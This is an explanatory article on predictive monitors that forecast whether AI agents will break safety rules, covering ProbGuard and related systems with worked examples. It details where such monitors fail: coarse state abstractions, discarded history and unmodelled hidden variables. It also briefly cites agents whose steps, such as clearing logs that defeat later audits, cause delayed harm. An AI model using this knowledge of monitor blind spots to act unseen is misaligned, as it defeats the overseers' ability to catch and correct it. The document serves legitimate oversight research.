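# Hidden state and the risks that predictive overseers of AI agents miss

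## Predictive overseers, states and observations

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or steering a robot through a house. A *monitor* is a second program that reads the record of the agent's run and outputs a risk estimate or an alarm. An *overseer* is a monitor combined with the power to intervene, which either software or people may exercise. Many monitors check whether the agent is breaking a rule now. A *predictive monitor*, or lookahead monitor, estimates the probability that the agent will break one later. That estimate can be badly wrong when the danger depends on something missing from the monitor's representation of the present, such as how much time has passed or a quantity that no sensor measures.

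*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one such monitor, describes a household agent whose user asks for dinner and goes off to answer the phone. The agent puts water on to boil. While the water heats, it is asked to fetch a package from the front porch, and it leaves the kitchen. Under the house's safety rule, the agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes away, it has not broken the rule, and both turning on the stove and going to the porch were part of its job. But the pot gets closer to boiling dry every minute, and no single action in the record made the situation dangerous.

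### Firing on the violation or on the forecast

A *reactive* monitor for this kitchen is a stopwatch that sounds at ten minutes. It always signals correctly whether the rule has been broken, but it gives no advance warning.

A predictive monitor needs a model of what the agent tends to do. Suppose, for illustration, that an absent agent has a one-in-five chance of coming back in any given minute. After one minute away, the probability that it will stay away until the ten-minute limit is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. After five minutes it is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, and after nine it is 80%. A monitor with a 30% threshold fires at minute five, which leaves five minutes to call the agent back, switch the stove off remotely or find a person.

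A stopwatch set to five minutes would do the same job, since any predictive monitor behaves like a rule about the record so far. But a predictive monitor derives its rule from a model of what happens next, so nobody has to write it by hand. For one stove, that is hardly worth the trouble. It is more useful for an agent with a command line, which can cause delayed damage in so many ways that people would soon struggle to write enough early warnings by hand.

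Runtime verification, which checks running systems against formal specifications, has a precise version of this contrast. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) splits a run into the prefix observed so far and the suffix still to come. An ordinary monitor reaches a verdict only once every possible suffix would satisfy the specification, or every one would violate it. A predictive monitor forecasts the suffix, so it can reach a verdict sooner. In the kitchen example, the agent might walk back in at any moment before the time is up, so a safe suffix remains possible and the ordinary monitor gives no verdict until then.

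*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls a guard "reactive" if it judges only the current state and the proposed action, even if it blocks actions before they run. In its example, an agent setting up a Python project changes the system-wide version of Python to get the code running. A reactive guard would probably allow this because it fixes the immediate problem. But the change also breaks package managers and services that depend on the old version, and the repair may mean reinstalling the system. Similarly, clearing out log files does no visible harm at the time but makes a later audit impossible. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent starts by searching the customer database, which is reasonable, but the run can still end in a violation without any step that looks malicious.

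Cases like these are the main argument for prediction. By the time the harm is visible, the logs are gone or the data has leaked, and it is too late for the overseer to intervene. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, provide some evidence on whether forecasting helps in practice. They trained a guard model that first summarizes where the run is heading and then uses that summary to judge the run. On LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, the attack success rate was 84.2% with no guard, 21.1% with a version of their guard that did no forecasting, and 7.5% with the full guard. Forecasting removed nearly two thirds of the failures that were left, but most of the improvement came from having a trained guard at all. When the researchers gave the guard the true continuation of each run in place of its own forecast, the rate was 5.3%, which suggests that better forecasts would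 reduce it only slightly further on this benchmark.

Few of these systems output a probability. The guard by Xiong and colleagues produces a safety label and a short rationale, and the one by Chen and colleagues computes a severity score from the policies that the predicted outcome would violate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, includes only one study that treats safety probabilistically, *ProbGuard*. Probabilities are still the clearest way to reason about what a forecast can miss, and using them requires a few definitions.

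### What the monitor has to go on

The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next. In the kitchen, this includes the burner setting, the water left in the pot, where the agent is and how long it has been gone. An *observation* is the part of the state that the monitor receives at one step, possibly with noise. For example, a switch and a door sensor might give "stove on, agent away". The *history* is the sequence of all observations so far in the run, such as "stove off, agent in", then "stove on, agent in", then "stove on, agent away" four times. The water level is a *hidden variable* because it affects the risk but no sensor measures it.

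*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) illustrates noisy observations with an airplane on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle may be about to cross the runway. The danger depends on the vehicle's position, but the monitor receives only the perception software's estimates of it. Those estimates are poor while the plane is far out, when aborting would be easiest. A single estimate is weak evidence, so the monitor calculates the risk from the sequence of estimates.

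Designers also discard information on purpose. An *abstraction* is a rule that maps many detailed states to a small set of symbolic ones. For example, a burner on low and a burner on high both become "stove on". Having only a small set of states reduces forecasting to arithmetic.

The usual tool for that arithmetic is a *Markov chain*: a set of states and, for each state, a list of probabilities for the state that comes next. Each entry in the list is a *transition probability*, and each list adds up to one. In the chain that Wang and colleagues learned from recorded runs of a household agent, the probability of moving from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" to "stove on, agent in the kitchen" is 31/184, about 17%. The chain has no other memory. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, then

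$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, s_{t-1}, \dots, s_0) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t).$$

This equation is the *Markov property*: given the present state, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the future.

Whether the property holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. For the illustrative agent above, it holds if the state includes the number of minutes the agent has been away, because what the agent did earlier then makes no difference to its chance of breaking the rule. In the same kitchen, the property fails if the state records only "stove on, agent away", because that state covers both an absence with a 13% chance of breaking the rule and one with an 80% chance.

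A forecast also needs a *horizon*, the number of steps ahead it covers. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of violating the specification within $h$ steps, and this probability can depend heavily on $h$. If each step lasts one minute and an agent has been away for three minutes, it cannot reach the ten-minute limit within five steps, so the risk at $h = 5$ is zero. At $h = 7$ it is $0.8^7$, about 21%.

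### Hidden states, and choices about them

A plain Markov chain treats the state as known. In a *hidden Markov model* (HMM), the state still follows a Markov chain, but the overseer can't see it directly. It sees only observations, which are more likely in some states than in others. A full pot and a nearly dry one both produce "stove on, agent away", but a microphone in the kitchen might pick up a rattle more often from the nearly dry pot. Hearing a rattle would then make it more likely that the pot is nearly dry, though it wouldn't prove it.

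*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) models a car that is on a dry road, on an icy patch, or off the road. The sensor reads "dry" on a dry road, but "icy" both on ice and off the road. After the readings dry, icy, the probability that the car has left the road is 1/10. After dry, icy, icy, it is 13/22, or about 59%. The routes through the model that produce those three readings have a combined probability of 11/20. The car is still on the road at the end of only one of them, which has probability 9/40. The probability that the car is still on the road is therefore 9/40 divided by 11/20, or 9/22, which leaves a 13/22 risk that it has left the road.

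Both records end in the same reading, but their risks differ by a factor of six. A monitor that used only the latest observation would have to assign both the same risk. One that uses the history can instead maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far.

An HMM describes a monitor that only watches, but an overseer also has to act. The *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models this by adding actions and their costs to the hidden states and observations. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) introduce it with a robot that has to find its way around an office building where many corridors look alike. A robot that responds only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising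 approach". The robot needs to remember what it has done and seen.

(In their paper the "agent" is whoever makes the decisions. In oversight that role belongs to the overseer, and the household agent is part of the world that the overseer is trying to read.)

In the kitchen, the overseer might do nothing, send someone to look at the pot, or cut the power to the stove. Doing nothing does no harm unless there is a fire. Cutting the power spoils dinner. Sending someone to look takes a few minutes and changes nothing about the pot, but it may reveal which of the other two choices is right. Kaelbling and colleagues draw no formal line between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. For example, calling the agent back to check the water yields an observation and also ends the agent's absence.

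### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. A *missed alarm* is a harm that occurs with no alarm before it, and a *false alarm* is an alarm in a run that would have stayed safe.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but leaves less time to act. With the threshold at 30%, the illustrative monitor fires at minute five, and about two thirds of its alarms are false because the agent would have come back in time anyway. At 70%, it fires at minute nine, and one alarm in five is false, but only one minute is left to act. Neither setting misses an over-long absence, since every ten-minute absence passes through minutes five and nine. However, both can miss a pot that started with very little water and boils dry at minute four.

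By the definition above, that is a missed alarm. Van der Maas and Junges use a stricter definition, which compares the monitor with the evidence rather than the outcome. They compute the risk that a given record supports and call the record unsafe if that risk is above a threshold. They count a missed alarm only when the monitor stays silent on an unsafe record. If nothing in the record indicated a low pot, the monitor was correct to stay silent, even though the kitchen burned. Skurka and colleagues similarly concede that what they call the ideal monitor, the one with the smallest average error that the observations permit, can still misjudge the risk, because the observations and the system are different things.

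Both ways of counting are useful, and the gap between them matters to anyone fixing an overseer that failed to warn of a harm. The overseer may have discarded the evidence. For example, the door sensor's timestamps may have shown that the agent had been away for nine minutes, while the abstraction kept only "stove on, agent away". In that case, a better abstraction would have caught the problem. It is also possible that the evidence never existed. If no sensor responds to the water level, directly or indirectly, a longer memory and a better model won't help, and the house needs another sensor or a stricter rule about leaving. Finally, the evidence may arrive too late. A smoke detector does respond to a pot that has boiled dry, but by then the overseer can only limit the damage. Whether the overseer can prevent the harm depends on how many steps lie between the first usable sign and the last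 moment when intervening would still work.

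## How a lookahead monitor computes the risk of an agent's run

ProbGuard, the source of the kitchen example, reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, which together define a state. It counts how the agent moved between states in past runs and turns the counts into a small table of transition probabilities. From this table it calculates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. Wang, Sun and colleagues described the first version in *Pro2Guard* in August 2025. The revised version, renamed ProbGuard for the 2026 ASE conference on software engineering, uses the same basic method.

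### From recorded runs to transition probabilities

A household robot might put a metal fork in a microwave and switch it on. To monitor this risk with ProbGuard, the designer writes two *predicates*, statements that are true or false at any moment: "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". ProbGuard evaluates both at every step and keeps only the answers, as a string of bits. A fork in a microwave that is off becomes 10, and the hazard is 11. With $k$ predicates there are at most $2^k$ symbolic states, so these two give at most four, plus one for the end of the task.

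The monitor ignores everything about the moment that its predicates don't cover. In both the fork example and the stove example, the predicates are just the clauses of the unsafe condition. A fact that makes the harm more likely but isn't part of its definition is therefore left out unless someone adds a predicate for it. In the fork example, the user has told the robot to heat the fork in the microwave, which is a clear warning. The monitor still estimates the risk at the start of the run at 4%, because no predicate covers the instruction.

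Next comes the counting. Let $n_{st}$ be the number of times the recorded runs went from symbolic state $s$ to symbolic state $t$. Dividing by all the moves out of $s$ would give a transition probability, but any move that never occurred in the recordings would then get a probability of zero. That is a bad default for accidents, which are rare in most recordings. So the designer specifies which moves are possible at all (a broken cup does not become whole again), and ProbGuard adds a small constant $\alpha$ to the count of each possible move. If $V(s)$ is the set of states that can follow $s$, the estimate for each $t$ in $V(s)$ is

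$$\hat P(s,t) = \frac{n_{st} + \alpha}{\sum_{u \in V(s)} (n_{su} + \alpha)},$$

and it is zero for every other $t$. The technique is known as *Laplace smoothing*. Suppose the recorded runs left a state 20 times, never for the unsafe state, and that four successors are possible. With $\alpha = 1$, the unsafe move gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. With so little data, that figure depends mostly on the choice of $\alpha$.

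### From transition probabilities to a risk

The safety rule for the fork is that the robot never enters state 11. In the notation of temporal logic, this is $\psi = \mathbf{AG}\,\neg\mathit{unsafe}$: on every path, at every step, the state is not unsafe. If $\hat M$ is the learned chain and $s$ is the current state, the overseer intervenes when

$$P_{\hat M}[\psi \mid s] < \theta,$$

that is, when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold $\theta$ that the user sets. (The 2025 version set its threshold on the risk of harm instead, so its 0.1 corresponds to 0.9 here.)

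A *model checker*, a program that computes whether and how probably a model satisfies a formula, does the calculation. Wang and colleagues use one called PRISM. Write $r(s)$ for the risk in state $s$, which is one minus the probability of staying safe. The risk is 1 in the unsafe state and 0 once the task has ended. Everywhere else it is the average of the risks one step later, weighted by how likely each step is:

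$$r(s) = \sum_t \hat P(s,t)\, r(t).$$

This gives one linear equation per state, and the model checker solves them together. In the fork example, the risk is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. The second figure would result, for example, if the robot's next step switched the microwave on with probability 0.33, took the fork out and returned to the start with probability 0.25, and otherwise ended the task, since $0.33 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.04 + 0.42 \times 0 = 0.34$. With $\theta = 0.95$, the overseer does nothing at the start and intervenes as soon as the fork goes in, two steps before the hazard.

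The query covers the whole remaining run, with no fixed horizon. This works only because runs end. If the task never finished and the hazard stayed reachable from every state, the equations would give every state a risk of 100%.

The chain is fixed once learned, so ProbGuard can solve the equations in advance and store one number per state. In the household domain, this cuts the delay at each decision from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50, even with 32 states. At run time the monitor only looks up the number for the current bit string, so nothing earlier in the run affects the result. The 2026 version adds a countdown to the state for rules with a deadline.

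When the probability falls below the threshold, the overseer can halt the run, ask the user to inspect the situation, or prompt the agent again with an explanation of why its current state is risky.

### Warnings in simulated traffic

Wang and colleagues ran the driving tests in simulated traffic, using Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The safety rules were to obey traffic laws and avoid collisions, and they chose scenarios known to produce violations. They recorded 30 runs per scenario to learn the chains, then measured how long before each violation the monitor raised an alarm.

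At a threshold of 0.3, the longest advance warning was 15.84 seconds, and the monitor raised no alarms in safe runs collected from six scenarios. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate in safe runs was 75%. At 0.7, the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor flagged every safe run, so its alarms could not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

In one scenario, a difficult left turn, the chain assigns a collision risk of about 42% when the car is moving and nobody with priority is ahead. The risk is 47% if the car is almost stationary instead, and 57% if it is moving and somebody with priority is ahead. With a threshold of 0.7, the overseer intervenes at any risk above 30%, so it intervenes in all three situations. The risks are this high partly because the researchers learned the chain from a stress test. On an ordinary road, the same bit strings would describe far safer moments, so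 the stored risks would be too high.

The result at 0.3 is more promising, but the 2025 version reported much less warning at the equivalent setting. With an alarm at any risk above 70%, the monitor gave advance warning in only one of seven scenarios, by 0.35 seconds. The way the monitor tracks traffic laws changed between the two versions, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on the 15.84 seconds.

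They also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier system that predicts the margin by which the car will satisfy a rule, measured in the rule's own units. REDriver gave no advance warning in two of the scenarios, even at its lowest published threshold. A single threshold is hard to choose because a margin of 0.4 means different things for speed and distance. Probabilities avoid this problem, since a 30% chance of staying safe means the same thing for any rule.

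### Halting the household robot, or prompting it again

The household tests used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o mini (a small OpenAI model) and a controller from SafeAgentBench, a safety benchmark for household agents. The researchers again recorded 30 runs per task. The 2025 version also reports results for AgentSpec, the same group's reactive system, which enforces handwritten rules.

| Overseer | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
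|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, prompting again | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| AgentSpec | – | 19.79% | 59.38% |

Halting the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevents nearly all the unsafe runs, but it also eliminates more than four fifths of the completed tasks. Prompting the agent again at the same threshold prevents about two thirds of the unsafe runs and keeps about 80% of the completions. Some of the lost completions were unsafe anyway, because a robot that heats the fork as instructed counts as having completed its task.

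AgentSpec's reactive rules halved the rate of unsafe runs without reducing the share of tasks completed. ProbGuard does worse on both measures when it halts the agent at 0.5. Prompting the agent again at 0.9 lowers the unsafe rate by almost six percentage points more than AgentSpec does, but it also lowers the completion rate by nearly twelve points. ProbGuard's stronger advantage here is that it saves labour, since AgentSpec needs people to write rules for each kind of task, while ProbGuard needs a definition of the unsafe state and some recorded runs. But the researchers learned a chain from runs of each task they tested, so the experiment doesn't show how well the monitor would work on a task with no recorded runs.

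### What thirty runs can guarantee

ProbGuard comes with a statistical guarantee of a type called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. If $r$ is the true risk and $\hat r$ is the risk computed from the learned chain, the guarantee has the form

$$\Pr\big(|\hat r - r| > \varepsilon\big) \le \delta.$$

Wang and colleagues analyse the case $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$: with 95% confidence, the computed risk is within ten percentage points of the true one. For the single question that the driving monitor has to answer, whether a run reaches an unsafe state, they calculate that this takes between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs. The lower figure matches a standard bound for estimating one probability from independent trials:

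$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{0.02} \approx 184.4.$$

The experiments used $n = 30$, for which the same bound gives an error of about 0.25. An estimated risk of 34% would therefore be compatible with a true risk anywhere from 9% to 59%.

A stronger guarantee covers every property expressible in a temporal logic at once, but it needs more data. For the household chains, it takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs. It is infeasible for the driving chains because a car's symbolic state almost never changes from one time step to the next. The probability of staying in the same state is above 99.9%, and the probability of moving to a particular other state can be below 1 in 100,000. Any chain with small time steps can have the same problem.

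Suppose a car leaves a state for a collision with probability 1 in 100,000 per step, and for safety with the same probability. Its eventual risk of collision is 50%. If the learned chain overestimates the probability of a collision by 1 in 100,000, the computed risk rises to 67%, and if it underestimates it by the same amount, the computed risk falls to zero. Wang and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a *conditioning number*, which bounds how much an error in the transition probabilities can grow in the computed risk. It is at most 481 for the household chains and between $10^7$ and $10^8$ for the driving ones. The number of runs required grows with the square of the conditioning number. For driving, they therefore dropped the smoothing and accepted the weaker guarantee, so the learned chain gives zero probability to any move they had not recorded.

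They acknowledge that 30 runs fall short of these bounds but argue that the monitor is effective in practice. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because an alarm only needs the estimate to be on the right side of the threshold, and in the household results it often was.

More runs would close this gap, but they would not fix a bad abstraction. The guarantee holds only if the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen symbolic states, and it bounds only the error in estimating that chain. If a state merges situations with different risks, its estimate settles on an average over them as the data grows. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of their results, since a coarse or incomplete abstraction may leave out delayed effects or behaviour that depends on history. They state that the guarantee does not cover the resulting errors.

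### State machines learned from agent traces

ProbGuard requires someone to write predicates, or at least define the unsafe state. The method in *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) requires neither. It labels each step of a recorded run with its activity, such as "user message" or "edit file", and builds a *finite-state machine*, which is a set of states with a list of the activities that may follow each one. The state is the last activity, so a system with 42 activities gets 43 states, including one for the start. Across twelve public datasets of agent runs, the machines had between 7 and 43 states, and the largest took about a tenth of a second to build in the timing tests.

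To predict failure, the researchers replay a run through the machine and record how often the agent visited each state, how long the messages were there, and how many errors occurred. They add measures of surprise, which are high when the agent makes moves that were rare in the recorded runs. A classifier trained on labelled runs combines these measurements into a risk score. The researchers report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

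On runs held out from training, the score was 0.941 for customer-service agents in telecoms, 0.903 for web tasks in WebArena and 0.799 for the coding agent SWE-agent. The lowest score, 0.703, was on SWE-smith, a synthetic coding dataset. Most of the labels record whether the agent completed its task, not whether it did harm. On ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels, the score was 0.894.

These scores use complete runs, but an overseer has to act before a run ends. On SWE-agent, the score was 0.656 after a quarter of the run and 0.726 after half. Cho and colleagues also tested simple rules that stop an agent when it keeps cycling through the same few states. On SWE-agent, these rules caught 95.5% of failures, on average about a third of the way through the run. Of their alarms, 85.9% were correct, but 84.3% of all runs failed anyway. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher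 on F1, the measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The evidence for the rules is better on the airline customer-service agents, where runs that triggered an alarm failed 1.27 times as often as runs overall.

Cho and colleagues also built their own version of ProbGuard for these datasets. It averaged 0.641 on five of them, against 0.817 for their own method. But the comparison is uneven, because they had no predicates for ProbGuard to use. Instead, they used the activities themselves as symbolic states and treated those most typical of failing runs as unsafe. Labeling "edit file" as unsafe is a poor substitute for a predicate that records whether a fork is in the microwave. Their classifier also used message lengths and error rates, which ProbGuard did not have. The comparison does show how much ProbGuard relies on good predicates.

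*PrefixGuard*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues, also avoids handwritten descriptions of the steps. It learns to convert raw records into typed steps, then trains a monitor to warn of failure during a run. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.900 on WebArena and 0.710 on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. This measure depends on how common failure is, so these scores are not comparable with the AUROC scores above.

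The machines of Cho and colleagues have even less memory than ProbGuard's symbolic states, since each state records only the last activity. But the classifier uses totals accumulated over the whole run, which make a large difference on SWE-agent. Scoring each run by whether its individual transitions look more like those of failing or successful runs gave an AUROC of 0.626. A few statistics about the whole sequence of activities, such as its length and how often it cycles, gave 0.782 without any message content. The full set of per-state features, in the same kind of simple classifier, gave 0.813. On SWE-smith, however, the transitions alone did about as well as the full set.

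## When the present state does not determine the risk

Looking up a risk from the present symbolic state does no harm if every situation that state represents carries the same risk. Probability theory has an exact condition for when merging states is harmless, and the kitchen example violates it.

### When a merged chain is still Markov

The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition in a textbook of the early 1960s. Take a Markov chain and sort its states into classes, so that an observer sees only which class the chain is in. The sequence of classes is itself a Markov chain if all the states in a class have the same total probability of moving to each class. In symbols, for any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same class, and for every class $B$,

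$$\sum_{t \in B} P(s,t) = \sum_{t \in B} P(s',t).$$

This property is called *lumpability*. The merged process is Markov for every starting distribution if and only if the condition holds, a theorem stated in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026).

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses Kemeny and Snell's example of the weather in the Land of Oz. A nice day there is always followed by rain or snow, with equal probability. After rain or snow, the next day has a 1/2 chance of the same weather and a 1/4 chance of each other kind. The chance of a nice day tomorrow is therefore 1/4 after either rain or snow, so a forecaster who only wants to tell nice days from bad ones loses no accuracy by merging rain and snow into "bad". Merging rain and nice days into "no snow" does lose accuracy, because the chance of snow tomorrow is 1/4 after rain but 1/2 after a nice day.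 The weather on earlier days then helps predict snow, since it gives a clue to whether today is rainy or nice.

Merging states can discard almost all the information about a system and still leave a Markov chain. Chakraborty gives the example of the Ehrenfest urn model, in which each step picks one of $N$ numbered balls at random and moves it to the other of two urns. The number of balls in the first urn is a Markov chain on its own, because the chance that it rises or falls depends only on how many balls are there, not on which ones. With 100 balls, the full arrangement takes 100 bits to describe in the long run, and the count carries about 4.4 of them. Once the count is known, the other 95 or so bits don't help predict how it will change.

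The urn satisfies the condition because its balls are interchangeable. Without such symmetry, the condition rarely holds exactly. Grimmett and Holmes (2025) give an argument in *Coalescence in Markov chains* that makes this precise. If the transition probabilities are drawn at random, two merged states satisfy the condition only if independently drawn numbers coincide, which has probability zero. Remembering a few past steps does not always help. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) points out that for some chains, no useful merger is Markov even for a forecaster who remembers the last $k$ classes.

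Real systems are not drawn at random, though, and narrowly failing the condition for merging states causes only a small error. The merged chain's probability for the next step is an average over the states in the class, so its error can't exceed the spread of those states' probabilities. The important quantity for a monitor is how much risk varies among the states grouped into one symbolic state.

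### One bit for ten minutes

Wang, Wei and colleagues give ProbGuard three predicates for the kitchen: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the elapsed time is at least $T$, which is ten minutes in their rule. The time predicate is either true or false, and during an absence it changes only when the agent breaks the rule. The symbolic state is therefore the same one minute into the absence as it is nine minutes in, with the stove on, the agent away and the limit not reached.

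The illustrative agent from earlier, which has a one-in-five chance of coming back in any given minute, shows how much this matters. Suppose a designer records a very large number of runs, each with one absence, and logs the state once a minute from the first minute away. An absence produces 4.33 of these records on average before the agent returns or reaches the limit, and 13.4% of absences reach the limit. So the learned chain moves from this state to the violation with probability 0.134/4.33, or 3.1%, and back to the kitchen with probability 20%. Otherwise it stays where it is. The eventual risk is then

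$$\frac{0.031}{0.031 + 0.200} \approx 0.134.$$

The monitor's estimate of 13% is correct at minute one, but by minute nine the true risk is 80% and the monitor still reports 13%. With the threshold at 30%, it never fires before the violation, while a monitor that included the minute in its state would fire at minute five.

The 13% is still accurate as the share of absences that end in a violation. A coarse chain can therefore be accurate enough for judging an agent before deployment but useless for monitoring a single run.

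ProbGuard's countdown for traffic rules with deadlines would also work here if the designer restated the rule as "whenever the agent leaves the stove on, it must return or switch the stove off within ten minutes". Each minute would then have its own state. But the countdown works only when the rule includes a time limit. A rule that simply forbids fires has none, so the state could stay the same while the pot got hotter.

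### A pot with three heat levels

Suppose a pot has three heat levels and starts at the lowest. At each step, the heat rises one level with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays the same. A rise from the third level starts a fire. The only sensor reads "normal" until then. Every pot eventually burns if nobody intervenes, so the overseer has to judge when the fire will start.

A memoryless monitor learns only how often a fire follows a normal reading in recorded runs. Each rise takes two steps on average and a fire takes three rises, so an average run contains six normal readings and then a fire. With enough runs, the monitor's estimate of the next-step risk settles at 1/6, or about 0.167, and it reports that same estimate at every moment.

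The true risk changes with the number of quiet steps so far. Only a pot on the third level can catch fire in the next step, and it does so with probability 1/2, so the risk is half the probability that the pot is on the third level. After three steps, there are eight equally likely sequences of rising and staying. The sequence with three rises has already ended in a fire. Of the seven others, three contain exactly two rises, which put the pot on the third level. The probability is therefore 3/7 and the risk is 3/14, or 0.214. After $n$ quiet steps, the same counting gives

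$$r_n = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\binom{n}{2}}{1 + n + \binom{n}{2}}.$$

| Quiet steps so far | Probability of the third level | True next-step risk | Memoryless estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 0.214 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 6/11 | 0.273 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 0.3125 | 0.167 |
| Very many | Close to 1 | Close to 0.5 | 0.167 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the memoryless monitor never raises an alarm. At 0.15 it raises one all the time, including at the first two moments, when a fire in the next step is impossible. No threshold makes it start raising alarms partway through a run. At either threshold, a monitor that computed the true risk would raise an alarm after the third quiet step, in time for seven pots in eight. The remaining one in eight rises three times in a row and burns at step three.

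Looking further ahead raises the memoryless estimate of the risk, but the estimate still doesn't change over time. The estimated risk within three steps is $1 - (5/6)^3$, or 0.42, at every moment. The true risk is 0.125 at the start, reaches 0.61 after three quiet steps, and climbs towards 0.875. With the unlimited horizon that ProbGuard uses, the estimate is 100% throughout, which is correct but doesn't help the overseer decide when to act.

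The error is also hard to notice. A fire immediately follows one in six of the moments at which the monitor reports 1/6, so comparing its probabilities with observed frequencies would reveal nothing wrong. Statistical tests of the Markov property can find the error because they check whether including the past improves the prediction.

The 1/6 also depends partly on the recordings. Suppose that in the recorded runs, somebody always switched the stove off after three steps. Each run would then supply three normal readings, and one run in eight would end in a fire, so the monitor would learn a risk of 1/24, a quarter of the earlier estimate for the same pot. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014), a paper on how learning agents can simplify their surroundings, gives a general formula in which the merged chain's probabilities are a weighted average over all the histories that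 share a state. The weights matter only when those histories have different probabilities, and a learned monitor's weights come from whichever runs were recorded.

For the same reason, a merger can work from one starting point and fail from another. If every pot started on the third level, a constant risk of 1/2 would be exactly right. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* uses the term *weakly lumpable* for chains whose merged version is Markov from at least one starting distribution. An overseer can rarely count on such a starting distribution, because it doesn't choose the kitchen's starting condition.

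### Discarded, unobserved or unmodelled

A monitor can miss a hidden risk because it discarded history it had received, because no sensor measured the relevant variable, or because its model left that variable out, and each cause has a different remedy.

In the kitchen clock example, the monitor discarded history: it received the time and kept only one bit of it. A forerunner of ProbGuard's method loses information in a similar way. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) examines how likely it is that eavesdroppers on a protocol for anonymous web browsing will see a message leave its true sender more than once. The log contains a count of these sightings, but the initial predicate records only whether the count is above one. Counts of zero and one therefore become the same state, although at one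 a single further sighting breaks the rule.

Their method can undo such a merger. When the learned chain violates the safety requirement in a way the logs don't support, the method searches the logs for a new predicate that separates the runs it had lumped together. This search starts only if the coarse chain fails the requirement. If averaging makes the chain look safe, the method accepts it, and its users have to check the model by other means. The method also explicitly assumes that the logged variables and the frequency of logging capture the relevant behaviour. In their tests on a water treatment plant, the log held 25 sensor readings and 26 variables from the control software, but it could not supply any quantity that nobody measured.

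The pot's heat is such a quantity. No reading responds to it before the fire, so a better abstraction of the readings would not help. The number of quiet steps is still informative, but only because the model specifies how heat builds up. An overseer with that model can work out that after five quiet steps the pot is on the third level with probability 5/8, but not whether this particular pot is. Of the pots that have stayed quiet for five steps, one in sixteen is still on the lowest level, and it sets off the same alarm as the others. Even the ideal monitor of Skurka and colleagues would treat these safe pots and the dangerous ones alike. To tell them apart, the overseer needs a thermometer or someone to check the pot.

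Now suppose the burner also has a high setting, on which the pot rises at every step, and the model doesn't include the burner. A pot on high always burns at step three. Just before that, an overseer that computes the table correctly calculates a risk of 0.125, which is below both thresholds, so it does nothing. The overseer is uncertain about the heat level, but its model contains only one rate of heating, so updating can't show that the rate is wrong.

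A model with the wrong variables can even mistake evidence of lower risk for evidence of higher risk, or the reverse. In one batch of stoves, half have a faulty thermostat that starts a fire with probability 1/2 at each step, and the rest never start one. The next-step risk is 1/4 at the beginning. Three quiet steps make a faulty thermostat much less likely, and the risk falls to 1/18. After the same three normal readings, the risk is therefore about 21% in a kitchen where heat builds up and under 6% in one where the fault was there from the start. An overseer can't tell from the readings alone which kind of kitchen it is watching.

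Recorded runs sometimes expose a missing variable. In the three-level model, one pot in eight burns at step three. If a fifth of the recorded pots had been on the high setting, 30% would have burned at step three, and comparing the timing of the fires with the model would show that something was wrong. But if nobody used the high setting during the recorded runs, the data contain no trace of it.

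### An agent that acts on its whole context

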